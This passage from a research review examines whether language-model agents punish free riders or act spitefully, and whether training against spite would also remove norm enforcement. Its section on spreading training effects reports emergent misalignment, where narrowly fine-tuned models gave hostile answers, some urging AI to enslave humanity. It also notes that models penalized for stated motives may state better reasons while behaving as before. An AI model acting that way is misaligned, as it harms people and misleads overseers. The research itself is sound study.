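The reasoning models did produce free riders, and most of these models had a higher ratio of punishment to reward. But the highest ratio, 0.88, and the figure for o1-preview each come from a single run of 15 rounds. The o1-mini agents joined the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time, so most of their free riding probably happened where nobody could fine them. One explained that without sanctions "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

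GPT-4o punished a thief in 98 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95, but in this game they used 0.00 and 0.05 punishments per reward. The lack of free riders explains part of the difference, and the list of possible actions probably explains some of it too. Guala's objection to the experiments with people also applies to the theft trials, where a model could only fine the thief or do nothing.

### Do the fines work?

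Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave models the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in sixteen cities. The models come from Alibaba's 2024 Qwen 2.5 family and range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Comparing sizes within one family separates the effect of size from differences between companies.

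| Size (billion parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment points received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

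A punishment stage lowered last-round contributions at every size. Teo compares this with a rise of about 12 tokens in people. That is a demanding baseline, because punishment made no significant difference in five of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied.

The last column shows whom the agents fined. At three of the model sizes, players who contributed more were fined more, which is the antisocial pattern. Only the largest model clearly aimed its fines at low contributors, but contributions in its groups did not rise.

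Revenge does not explain the antisocial fines. A player who received more punishment in one round was not much more or less likely to punish in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, high contributors drew the most punishment even in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Teo treats the targeting as provisional, because its direction changed with model size and its strength changed with the wording of the prompt. The recorded amount of punishment may also be too low, because the software recorded a fine of zero whenever it could not interpret a model's answer.

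*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found similar failures in a wider set of models. A punishment stage lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most (rank correlation −0.84) and did not change in the two models that never punished. Causation could run in either direction, since a group whose contributions are falling has more free riders to punish.

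Punishment does sometimes work. In a simulation from *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents used costly punishment in every run, and last-round contributions were always higher than in groups without punishment. After the first fines, contributions stayed high and the agents did not need to fine anyone again. The fifty-round games with people went much the same way.

Part of the problem is how agents respond to punishment. Fines deter free riding only if the people fined contribute more afterwards, as most low contributors did in the 1996 experiment. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) studied a milder sanction in groups of small models, mostly from 2024. Agents rated one another after each round, and those with poor ratings were less likely to join good groups. The agents recognized free riders and rated them lower. But the ratings barely changed how much low contributors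 gave in the next round, and fewer than one agent in a hundred lost its place in the community. Discussion before each round had a far larger effect on low contributors. Communication also mattered most in Alsobay and colleagues' games with people.

Gupta and colleagues let language-model agents give up some of their own payoff to punish others who overfished a shared lake, but did not test the effect of this punishment. They removed punishment only in a simulation of simple rule-following agents, and cooperation there collapsed. In the language-model experiments, they removed imitation and voting instead.

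### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents could also agree on rules that require punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether they would, using OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-OSS-120B. Six agents played one of three games, and every ten turns they could propose rules and vote on them. In other runs, the agents received rules from an outside program that repeatedly altered a set of rules, tried it in simulation and kept the versions that scored best.

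In the 30 runs where agents wrote their own rules, no agent proposed that members pay to punish one another. The search did find such a rule for the public goods game. Under that rule, agents were to contribute all ten of their tokens and spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less.

The figure of 30 overstates the evidence. Only the ten runs of the public goods game gave agents an action for punishing. In a game on a grid they could attack or steal, which might have served as punishment, and in a trading game they had no such action. The search also had help from its instructions, which listed the punishment action and explained why agents gain by free riding. The criteria in the prompt for judging candidate rules included whether they helped resist free riding. The game instructions also described punishment to the agents, but the prompt for proposing rules did not mention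 it.

In 29 of the 30 runs that Niranjani and colleagues report, the agents adopted penalties for members who fell short, such as an automatic deduction. This count points against the researchers' suggestion that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members. But the agents gave no one the job of carrying out the penalties. They wrote the rules as if the simulation would enforce them, and it did not.

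The punishment rule may have had little effect. In this game, a free rider among five full contributors gains 7.5 tokens, and a one-token fine takes three tokens from its target, so at least three players would have to fine the same person to make free riding unprofitable. Under the evolved rules, agents contributed nearly everything and spent almost nothing on punishment. Most of the improvement may have come from the instruction to contribute ten tokens, though the threat of fines could have helped.

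The evolved rules were also inflexible. The search had developed them for a pot that multiplied contributions by 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the rules. They scored each run on the group's wealth and how many agents survived a periodic elimination of the poorest, and deducted for conflict.

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
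|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier is 0.75, each token in the pot loses a quarter of its value, so a group does best by contributing nothing. Agents who wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adjusted to it, while those with the evolved rules kept contributing and ended up worse off than agents with no rules. This resembles the harmful customs in Boyd and Richerson's model, because agents followed a rule to contribute after it had become harmful, and the same rules required them to fine anyone who stopped.

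### Envy and spite

A language model that fines free riders may simply be acting against whoever is ahead. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Eight models, most of them from 2025, chose among four ways of allocating points to themselves and a rival model. The table shows one version of the game, and its last column applies the previous section's model of weights on other people's earnings.

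| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Best option if the weight on the rival's points is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Above −0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Between −0.17 and −0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | Between −0.67 and −0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | Below −0.75 |

A selfish agent chooses A. An agent that chooses D gives up six points to take 13 from its rival. The models first chose without information about the contest, then learned whether they were ahead or behind, and finally saw a choice attributed to the rival. They could change their answer at each step.

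Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B, giving up one point to reduce the rival's score by six. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that hurt the rival badly and also lowered its own score. In another version, a Qwen 3 model switched its choice in response to an aggressive choice by its rival, giving up four points to lower the rival's score.

These choices look spiteful but may not be, because the instructions described the game as an evaluation and told models where they stood relative to a competitor. A model that thinks the goal is to outscore the competitor has a reason to choose B even if it is indifferent to the competitor. Macé and colleagues' definition of spite requires an intrinsic motivation, so a fairer test would offer the same four options without the contest.

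The scoring has problems too. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe one of their three measures as self-interest, but its formula scores a model higher the more of its own points it gives up. In the version with a constant gap between the players' points, Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably chose the same option. Yet they call Mistral cooperative and say that Claude's ethical explanations may mask competitiveness.

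Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models psychological questionnaires about envy, adapted so that the rival was another model. Average ratings of distress at being outperformed ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a scale from 1 to 7, but when asked directly, the models mostly denied being envious. The researchers acknowledge that models may give socially desirable answers or describe emotions they do not have, so the models' choices are better evidence than their ratings.

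Envy and norm enforcement are hard to tell apart when the free rider is also the richest player, as in the public goods game. DeepSeek-V3's behavior is weak evidence that they can differ. It punished thieves in 95 of 100 trials, but in the allocation game it chose the mildest option that set its rival back. A better test would give the same model both kinds of choice, have it give up the same amount of its own payoff to reduce another player's by a given amount, and include contributors who are ahead.

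### Newer models, and the effect of training

Models from 2026 may be far more cooperative than o1 was. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested several of them on a choice between an action that was better for the individual agent and one that helped the group but lowered the agent's own payoff. When helping was against their private interest, Anthropic's Fable helped in 97.9 percent of cases and its Opus in 46.3 percent. Both understood the payoffs perfectly. Fable helped even though the experiment's instructions had set private payoff as the objective. These figures measure contributing, however, and Li and Shirado's results show that a model's contributions reveal little about whether it will punish.

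*Avalon-M1* (2026) is unusual in following one model through its training. The developers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, and rewarded results for the group. They had saved versions of a smaller model, Avalon-M1-Mini, play the public goods game. Without punishment, average contributions were 81 percent of the tokens at training step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150, and had only partly recovered by step 200. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

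Judging by what the agents wrote, the collapse does not seem to reflect growing selfishness. As training went on, more of them mentioned the safety of keeping their tokens, but explicit talk of self-interest did not increase. The threat of punishment alone may have raised contributions, as it did in the first round of the 1996 experiment. We can't tell from high contributions how often agents fined one another, or why.

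Apart from this case, nearly all of the evidence comes from finished models, so it does not show which part of training made them punish. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human text, which describes both revenge and fair punishment. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, and many now add reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning. Any of these stages could make a model willing to fine thieves.

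Two of the studies separated some of the causes, but only for contributions. Li and Shirado asked the same GPT-4o to reason in steps before answering, and with 15 steps the share of trials in which it contributed to the pot fell from 96% to 33%. Reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation without new training, but Li and Shirado did not repeat this test with the punishment games. Teo found that instruction training raised models' first-round contributions, but reported punishment only for the trained versions.

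To find out where punishment comes from, researchers would have to test one model on the same punishment games after each stage of its training, with targets that include free riders, contributors and players who are merely ahead. If the model already fined contributors before instruction training but started fining free riders only after it, that would be some evidence that the two kinds of punishment have different sources.

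## Would training against spite also remove the punishment of free riders?

The answer depends on what developers change. Some of the changes that Macé and colleagues propose would hardly affect fines on free riders, while others could remove most of them. There is no direct test, so the evidence comes from working through each change in the four-player game, from simulated agents that learned to punish under different rewards, and from studies of how training one behavior in a language model alters others.

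### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues think an agent could acquire spite because it works as a commitment device. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver would rather crash than let the other win, and the other knows this, the other will probably swerve. Training on such games may therefore favor spiteful agents, although it should not if opponents cannot observe their preferences, according to theoretical work that the proposal cites. The proposed remedy is to leave out games with "strategic substitution", in which more effort by one player lowers what the other gains from more effort. In Chicken, a driver gains less by keeping going when the other driver is more likely to keep going.

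Agents could also learn spite because it directly helps them earn reward. When developers select whichever agent scores highest, an agent can win by hurting its rivals. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that train the same skills, and giving agents some reward for benefiting others.

Spite could also come from imitation. A model may learn from a person "who often retaliates even when it doesn't benefit them", and a wish to harm may be the simplest motive that reproduces that person's choices. Developers could instruct the people who provide examples, or filter the examples afterwards.

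Finally, an agent may generalize badly and become spiteful even if its training put little pressure on it to do so. Human vengefulness probably exists because it deters, yet people often take far more revenge than deterrence requires. To address this, Macé and colleagues suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing any spiteful behavior found there.

They do not tie every change to one source of spite, but most changes fit one source better than the others. The last column of the table is inferred from the four-player game.

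| Source of spite | Proposed change | Likely effect on fines against free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment device | Drop games like Chicken | Small, unless developers also drop games in which members decide who will punish |
| Proxy for reward | Score agents on absolute results | Fines survive in long games and disappear in one-round games |
| Proxy for reward | Replace zero-sum games | Almost none |
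| Proxy for reward | Reward benefit to others | Fewer fines in short games, more on behalf of strangers in long ones |
| Imitation | Filter out retaliatory examples | Large, if developers filter without regard to what the target did |
| Faulty generalization | Provoke spiteful behavior and penalize it | Large, if the penalty covers fines on free riders |

### Working through the changes

Suppose a developer scores agent A on how far its earnings exceed the average earnings of the other three players. At a punishment ratio of 3 to 1, each token A spends on a fine lowers both its own earnings and the others' average by one. A's score therefore stays the same whether it fines a free rider or a full contributor. The scoring does discourage contributions, since each token A contributes lowers its score by one point, because A loses 0.6 and each of the others gains 0.4.

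Under absolute scoring, an agent again loses score when it fines another player. Fining a contributor gains it nothing in return, and fining D helps it only if D contributes in later rounds, so the length of the training games matters as much as the scoring rule. An agent trained only on one-round games would lose score on every fine and learn never to punish. An agent trained on long games with the same partners would gain from fines that got D to contribute, but it would gain even more if B and C imposed them instead. To teach it to punish free riders itself, developers would have to include games in which no one else does.

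Replacing zero-sum games in training should not weaken the punishment of free riders. In these games, one player's gain is always another's loss, so the players have no common benefit to free ride on and get no practice in punishing free riders.

Dropping games with strategic substitution needs more care, because the decision to punish often has the same structure. Once B and C have taken more than 12 tokens from D, D no longer gains by free riding, and A gains nothing by adding to the fine. A developer who removed every game with this structure would also remove the games in which agents learn to divide the work of punishing.

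Rewarding benefit to others can either weaken or strengthen punishment. Let A's reward be its own earnings plus a weight w on everyone else's. If A pays five tokens to fine D 15, A's reward falls by 5 + 15w. If D then contributes everything, A, B and C each gain eight tokens per round and D gives up 12, which A values at 8 + 4w. A comes out ahead after one more round if w is zero, and after two if w is one. In the last round, an agent trained this way would be even less willing to pay for a fine than a selfish one.

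Among strangers, the weight has the opposite effect. If A never meets D again, a selfish A gains nothing from D's reform. But in each later round, D's contribution gives three strangers eight tokens each and costs D 12, so A values the round at 12w. With a weight of one, these gains cover the cost of the fine after two rounds, provided D keeps contributing. A public-spirited agent would therefore punish on behalf of strangers without any ill will. But it would have to understand the effects on D's later groups, and training would have to reward it for them.

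Filtering training examples could easily remove too much. The description of someone who retaliates without benefit fits a vengeful person, but also the Zurich cooperators who fined defectors in a single anonymous round. If developers discard every example in which someone gives something up to harm another and gains nothing, they will discard both. If they filter by target instead, they can keep fines on free riders and drop fines on contributors. But some of the examples they keep will come from people who wanted the free rider to suffer, a motive that Macé and colleagues also want to remove.

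Penalizing spite requires the same judgment about which punishments count. Macé and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning behind a punishment, but models' descriptions of motives are not very reliable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of the motives in a scenario with ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and found that the models underrepresented malice and overreported virtue. Penalizing a model based on its stated reasons may also lead it to state better reasons while punishing as before.

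How long these effects would last depends on how training forms an agent's goals, which the proposal leaves open. If only the final training objective and the model's built-in tendencies matter, agents that later train on long games with free riders would learn to punish again, whatever developers had filtered out earlier. But if motives that form early become lasting goals, an agent that first learned never to hurt anyone might not learn to punish afterwards, and developers would have to teach restraint and punishment together.

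### Agents that learned whom to punish

In simulations, the choice of reward can determine which agents get punished. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents by reinforcement learning and gave some of them the dislike of inequality from Fehr and Schmidt's model. The agents collected apples on a grid, earning one point for each. In the Harvest game, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so an agent that strips a patch ruins it for everyone. In the Cleanup game, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. Any agent could give up one point to make another lose 50.

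Some agents lost reward when others were ahead of them, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. In the setting that worked best, such an agent lost 1.25 points for each point by which another agent's recent earnings exceeded its own. One envious agent in five was enough to save the apples in Harvest, because it fined the agents that took too many. The fines used up a huge share of what the group produced, even though the fined agent lost 50 points for each point the fining agent gave up. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where a fine can discourage idleness but does not make cleaning more attractive.

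Other agents lost reward when they were ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to guilt. Groups of these agents solved Cleanup without the heavy losses to fines, and two of the five agents regularly cleared large amounts of waste. But the method worked only when nearly every agent in the group had this penalty, and Hughes and colleagues call such agents "quite exploitable".

Envious agents also harmed players who had done nothing wrong. In a separate test, one player started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. The same reward term produced both this behavior and the policing in Harvest, so removing it would remove both. If a language model fines free riders out of something like envy, anti-spite training would probably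 end the fines.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) instead made the reward depend on the target's conduct. Their agents collected several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous, and any agent that ate a forbidden berry changed color to the others. An agent that fired a punishing beam at another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target had broken the rule, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

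The agents soon stopped punishing those who had not broken the rule. They got better at punishing those who had, and after that they ate fewer forbidden berries. Each agent was rewarded only for its own points, so the selective punishment required no preference about what happened to the others. But the bounty also removed the second-order free-rider problem, since every agent profited from punishing, and the environment identified the offenders. Groups outside a simulation would have to reward punishers and identify offenders themselves.

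In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents worked out the rule themselves. Each agent learned to predict, from a public record of past punishments, which behavior the group would punish. It received a bonus for punishing that behavior and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. The agents also had a selfish reason to fire at one another, because that kept rivals away from the food.

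Groups with this training earned more than groups without it. The number of punishments stayed about the same in one game and rose in the other, so Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the agents used punishment. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training against harm to the innocent while preserving norm enforcement. Its weakness is that the agents enforced whatever pattern emerged early on. In one game, some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished departures from that pattern.

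Agents may not need a special bonus for punishing if it improves their reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied learning agents that could punish cooperators as well as defectors. Punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation, especially when agents could also choose partners by reputation. Adding punishment by third parties produced the most cooperation, but groups whose agents punished only their own partners earned the most in total.

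The most relevant experiment with a language model is in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), which trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. When the reward included a penalty only for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, the trained model still mostly retaliated against defectors. A model rewarded instead for the two players' combined earnings cooperated almost regardless of what its partner did.

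The results differ because the rewards do. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, the pair earns more in total when one player cooperates with a defector than when both defect, so a reward for the total favors cooperating with defectors. The penalty for betraying cooperators doesn't depend on how the model treats defectors. Training with either reward would count as making a model less harmful, but only the reward for the total removed retaliation.

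Retaliation in this game means withholding cooperation, which protects the retaliator's own earnings, whereas someone who fines a free rider pays to do so. A model might keep retaliating but stop fining free riders. *MoralReason* (2025) also casts doubt on how far the training generalizes, because Tennant and colleagues tested the model on games much like the one they trained it on and used many training steps.

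Training can also produce retaliation without any reward for harming others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's choices affect what its opponents learn. The models learned tit-for-tat, cooperating with partners who cooperate and retaliating against those who do not. When another agent trained for its own reward against one of these models, it could not exploit the model and learned to cooperate. After about 50 training steps, the same kind of agent began to exploit a GPT-OSS-120B that had not been trained with Advantage Alignment.

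In the berry games and the prisoner's dilemma, selective punishment emerged where the reward depended on who was punished. None of these studies started with a spiteful agent and tried to train the spite out. They show that an agent can enforce norms without being spiteful, but an agent that already does both might lose both in training.

### When training spreads to other traits

Unlike simulated agents, which start out knowing nothing about people, a language model already has associations between behaviors, and training on one behavior can shift many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training.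 Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This may be because a broad change of character is easier for a model to learn than a narrow exception, a finding that *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports from other work.

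If anti-spite training spreads in the same way, a model that learned not to retaliate in one kind of game might become more lenient everywhere and stop fining free riders in games it had never seen. Pushing a model towards one good trait can also change others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that 40.7 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were misaligned after it was trained on risky financial data. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty lowered that to between 21 and 24 percent, although the adjustment was based only on examples about honesty.

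Harmful traits cluster in people too. In a 2018 study by Morten Moshagen and others, spitefulness among 1,261 people correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism. A commenter on the proposal concluded from this that training an AI to be less psychopathic or sadistic would probably make it less spiteful as well.

If the punishment of free riders belonged to the same group of traits as spite, training against spite could remove it too. The experiments with people suggest that much of this punishment does not belong to that group, since people disposed to free ride and people disposed to cooperate fined low contributors at similar rates. But a language model could associate punishing with cruelty or with justice, and we would have to test a given model to find out which association is stronger.

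How far training spreads also depends on the reasons given in the examples. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier report of the insecure-code experiments, found that the model stayed aligned elsewhere when the training data gave a harmless reason for the flawed code, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that examples of an agent declining to fine a contributor, and explaining that the contributor did nothing wrong, would teach the model a narrower lesson than examples of an agent that never harms anyone.

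Developers can also add a penalty that discourages a model from changing its answers where the training is not meant to apply. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that avoided broad misalignment with such a penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence. A developer could use one to keep a model's treatment of free riders steady while training it not to harm contributors.

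Emergent misalignment also affects a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could be used to predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards. The internal changes on training and test prompts overlapped moderately or strongly. Before running any games, developers might use the same comparison to see whether anti-spite training changes a model's response to free riders in the same way as its response to contributors.

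Most of these experiments train a model only on one narrow kind of data, which exaggerates the effect if real training mixes in a lot of ordinary material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a similar argument. GPT-4o is a counterexample to the strongest version of the worry, because it fined thieves almost every time even though its developers had already trained it to be a harmless assistant.

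Developers could instead suppress spite inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compared two small models' internal activity when they displayed a trait, such as evil or flattery, with their activity when they did not. The difference is the trait's persona vector. Subtracting it after training reversed unwanted changes in character but lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Adding it during training worked better. The added vector already supplied the trait that the bad data would have taught, so training changed the models' own character less, and they lost little or no ability.

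The knowledge test would not show whether a model had stopped punishing free riders. Whether a spite vector included that punishment would depend on the examples used to build it. If researchers compared answers that fine a free rider with answers that do not, the vector would contain punishment, and subtracting the vector would remove punishment. If the answers in both sets fined free riders, and those in one set also harmed contributors, the vector should contain much less punishment.

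Even a well-chosen vector might work only in some settings. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model represents the same trait differently depending on the character it is playing. A developer might suppress spite in the standard assistant but still see it when the model plays a tough negotiator.

### Punishments that never happen in training

Anti-spite training could also leave an agent that punishes far too harshly. Macé and colleagues use the example of grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other side defects once and then punishes for the rest of the game. If training produces two agents that both follow it, neither defects, so both earn the full benefit of cooperation without ever punishing. An agent that would forgive after one round earns the same score, so training doesn't favor the milder agent, and the harsh response remains until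 a defection triggers it. Macé and colleagues add that an intrinsic wish to punish may be simpler for a model to learn than the habit of working out what each punishment would achieve.

After training, accidental failures to cooperate set off the punishment. If two agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing to cooperate by mistake in any round, their chance of getting through a hundred rounds without a mistake is about 13 percent. After the first mistake, two grim-trigger agents would punish each other indefinitely.

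Some of the proposed changes would make this more likely. If developers remove conflict from the training games and retaliation from the examples, agents will meet fewer defections, and training will have fewer chances to correct excessive responses. Deliberately provoking conflict has the opposite effect, because the agent has to act on its threat and the developer can score what it does.

A lack of free riders may also make agents forget how to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop updating their agents' predictor of what the group would punish after a fixed time. When the updates continued, group earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest two explanations but could not tell which was right. Once the agents had stopped free riding, the predictor may have received no more examples of it and lost the ability to recognize it, so free riding returned. Alternatively, stray punishments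 of cooperators may have taught the predictor to recommend more such punishments.

Köster and colleagues saw something similar when only the poisonous berry was forbidden, as some groups relapsed into punishing agents that had broken no rule. When a harmless berry was forbidden too, the agents saw more violations early in training, and groups that had learned to punish accurately did not relapse. The rule against the harmless berry apparently gave them practice, though Köster and colleagues left the exact mechanism to later research.

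Agents can learn what a rule forbids without seeing anyone punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents assume that most others follow a common set of norms and infer those norms from what others do and avoid doing. This takes far less experience than learning from sanctions, and the norms persist as new agents replace old ones. But the agents comply because breaking a norm they believe in lowers their own reward. An agent can know a rule and still be unwilling to give up reward to enforce it.

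Developers who want agents to punish proportionately would therefore need to keep some free riders in the training games. They should include agents that free ride once by accident and then resume contributing, since these are the cases where harsh and proportionate punishers behave differently.

### An experiment that would test separability

The experiment proposed here combines methods from the studies above. Researchers would start with a model that reliably pays to harm contributors, so that there is spite for the training to remove. If they could not find one, they could train one using the method in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which computed the choices that would maximize a utility function and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. To make the model spiteful, the utility function could give every other player's earnings a weight of −0.5.

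The researchers would then make several copies of the spiteful model and train each one differently:

- with absolute scores in long games;
- with a reward for the group's total earnings;
- with a penalty for fining contributors;
- with a penalty for all harm to other players;
- with the same amount of unrelated training, as a control.

The copy penalized only for fining contributors should never meet a free rider during this training. If it later stops fining free riders, the effect must have spread from contributors to free riders. The copy penalized for all harm shows the effect of the crude version of the training. Each kind of training needs several runs because emergent misalignment is uneven and a single run could mislead.

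The test games would vary the punishment ratio, the target, whether the target learns of the fine, and how many rounds remain. The outcomes below distinguish three results.

| Test | Only harm to contributors is gone | Any wish to harm for its own sake is gone | All punishment is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor, in any conditions | No fine | No fine | No fine |
| A free rider, many rounds left, 3 to 1 | Fine | Fine | No fine |
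| A free rider, many rounds left, 1 to 1 | Fine, perhaps less often | Fine, if later gains cover the price | No fine |
| A free rider who will never learn of the fine | Fine | No fine | No fine |
| A free rider in the last round | Fine | No fine | No fine |

Macé and colleagues hope for the result in the middle column, and critics should fear the one in the right-hand column. An agent in the left-hand column might still be retributive by the proposal's definition, or it might follow a fixed rule about free riders. Letting the free rider repay the group first would help to distinguish these two explanations.

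Some of the games should avoid the familiar laboratory format, and others should change the character the model plays. The researchers should also record the size of each fine and whether fines stop once a free rider starts contributing again. A simple count of fines would miss a grim-trigger policy, in which the model keeps fining a player who has resumed contributing.

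## What would agents and groups lose if they could not punish?

In the worst case, anti-spite training would remove every kind of punishment. An agent dealing with one partner might then get worse terms, because nobody would expect it to retaliate, and a group of such agents might be unable to stop free riders. An agent can often avoid worse terms by refusing to deal with a partner who cheats, but refusal works much less well in a group.

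### Worse deals for a single agent

Macé and colleagues themselves raise the problem that an AI that shares human values will probably get worse offers if competitors see it as less spiteful. Suppose a rival offers A some of ten tokens in an ultimatum game. If A cares only about its own earnings, it accepts one token. If A also puts a weight of −0.5 on the rival's earnings, it values three tokens for itself and seven for the rival at −0.5 tokens, so it refuses three but accepts four. A rival who knows this offers four, so A would get three fewer tokens without its spite.

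If every agent lost its spite at once, they would lose nothing on average, because each would gain back when making offers what it lost when receiving them. If only one developer trained spite out of its agents, that developer would bear the loss. Macé and colleagues accept that supporters of the training must show that it does not significantly harm competitiveness.

They still expect the effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know what determines an agent's preferences. Suppose the rival knows only how common spiteful agents are. An offer of four always earns the rival six tokens, while an offer of one earns nine from an agent without spite and nothing from a spiteful one. The rival earns more on average by offering four as long as more than a third of agents are spiteful, and removing spite from one agent does not change that.

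But when a developer trains a model, the change may reach a great many copies. If those copies make up much of the market, the share of spiteful agents falls and offers fall with it. Rivals may also know which model they are facing. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed so much between generations that a rival that knew one version could misjudge the next.

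Rivals can learn from direct experience too. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds. Those changes were visible in the opponent's moves, whereas a willingness to refuse bad offers stays hidden until someone makes one. In repeated dealings, though, a rival can make a bad offer and see whether the agent refuses it. A rival's ignorance of how the agent would respond therefore protects the agent best in single encounters with strangers.

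Macé and colleagues also argue that some rivals will have committed to a demand before they learn anything about the agent. Suppose such a rival demands seven of ten tokens. A spiteful A refuses and both get nothing, while an A trained out of spite accepts, which earns A three tokens and the rival seven. If every rival is either committed in this way or fully responsive to A's preferences, spite raises A's average earnings only when more than half are responsive. It never raises the pair's total, because it moves three tokens from a responsive rival to A and destroys all ten when the rival is committed. Nobody knows which kind of rival AI agents will mostly meet.

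Their last reply is that the training matters most where developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, and that people lose nothing when a misaligned system gets worse deals. That is a fair point about misaligned systems, but developers can't tell in advance which systems those will be, so they would train the others too. If an agent gets a worse deal when buying or negotiating for a user, the user loses. Macé and colleagues judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative", and these replies seem to support about that much confidence.

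### When refusing to deal is enough

An agent that never sacrifices its own payoff to harm others can still stop cooperating. In a common version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn three points each and two defectors earn one each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns five and leaves the cooperator with nothing. A partner who defects against a cooperative agent A therefore gains two points once. If A then stops cooperating for good, the partner loses two points in every later round, so defecting is a bad choice if the partner expects more than one further round. A needs no ill will to refuse, because cooperating with a defector earns it zero and defecting earns it one.

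*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports experiments that measured what an agent loses when it does not punish. In one game, two agents talked and then proposed how to split some coins, which were worth ten points each to one agent and one point each to the other. The researchers trained some agents on the pair's combined reward, some on their own reward alone, and some with Advantage Alignment, which taught them to reciprocate.

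| Pairing | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward with combined reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined reward with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Combined reward with reciprocal | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| Reciprocal with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The agents trained on combined reward did best with one another and worst with selfish partners. Even the reciprocal agents took advantage of them. Reciprocal agents lost little to selfish ones, and their only defense was to claim more coins for themselves, which is in their own interest. Training against spite would endanger this defense only if it also taught agents to keep giving to partners who take.

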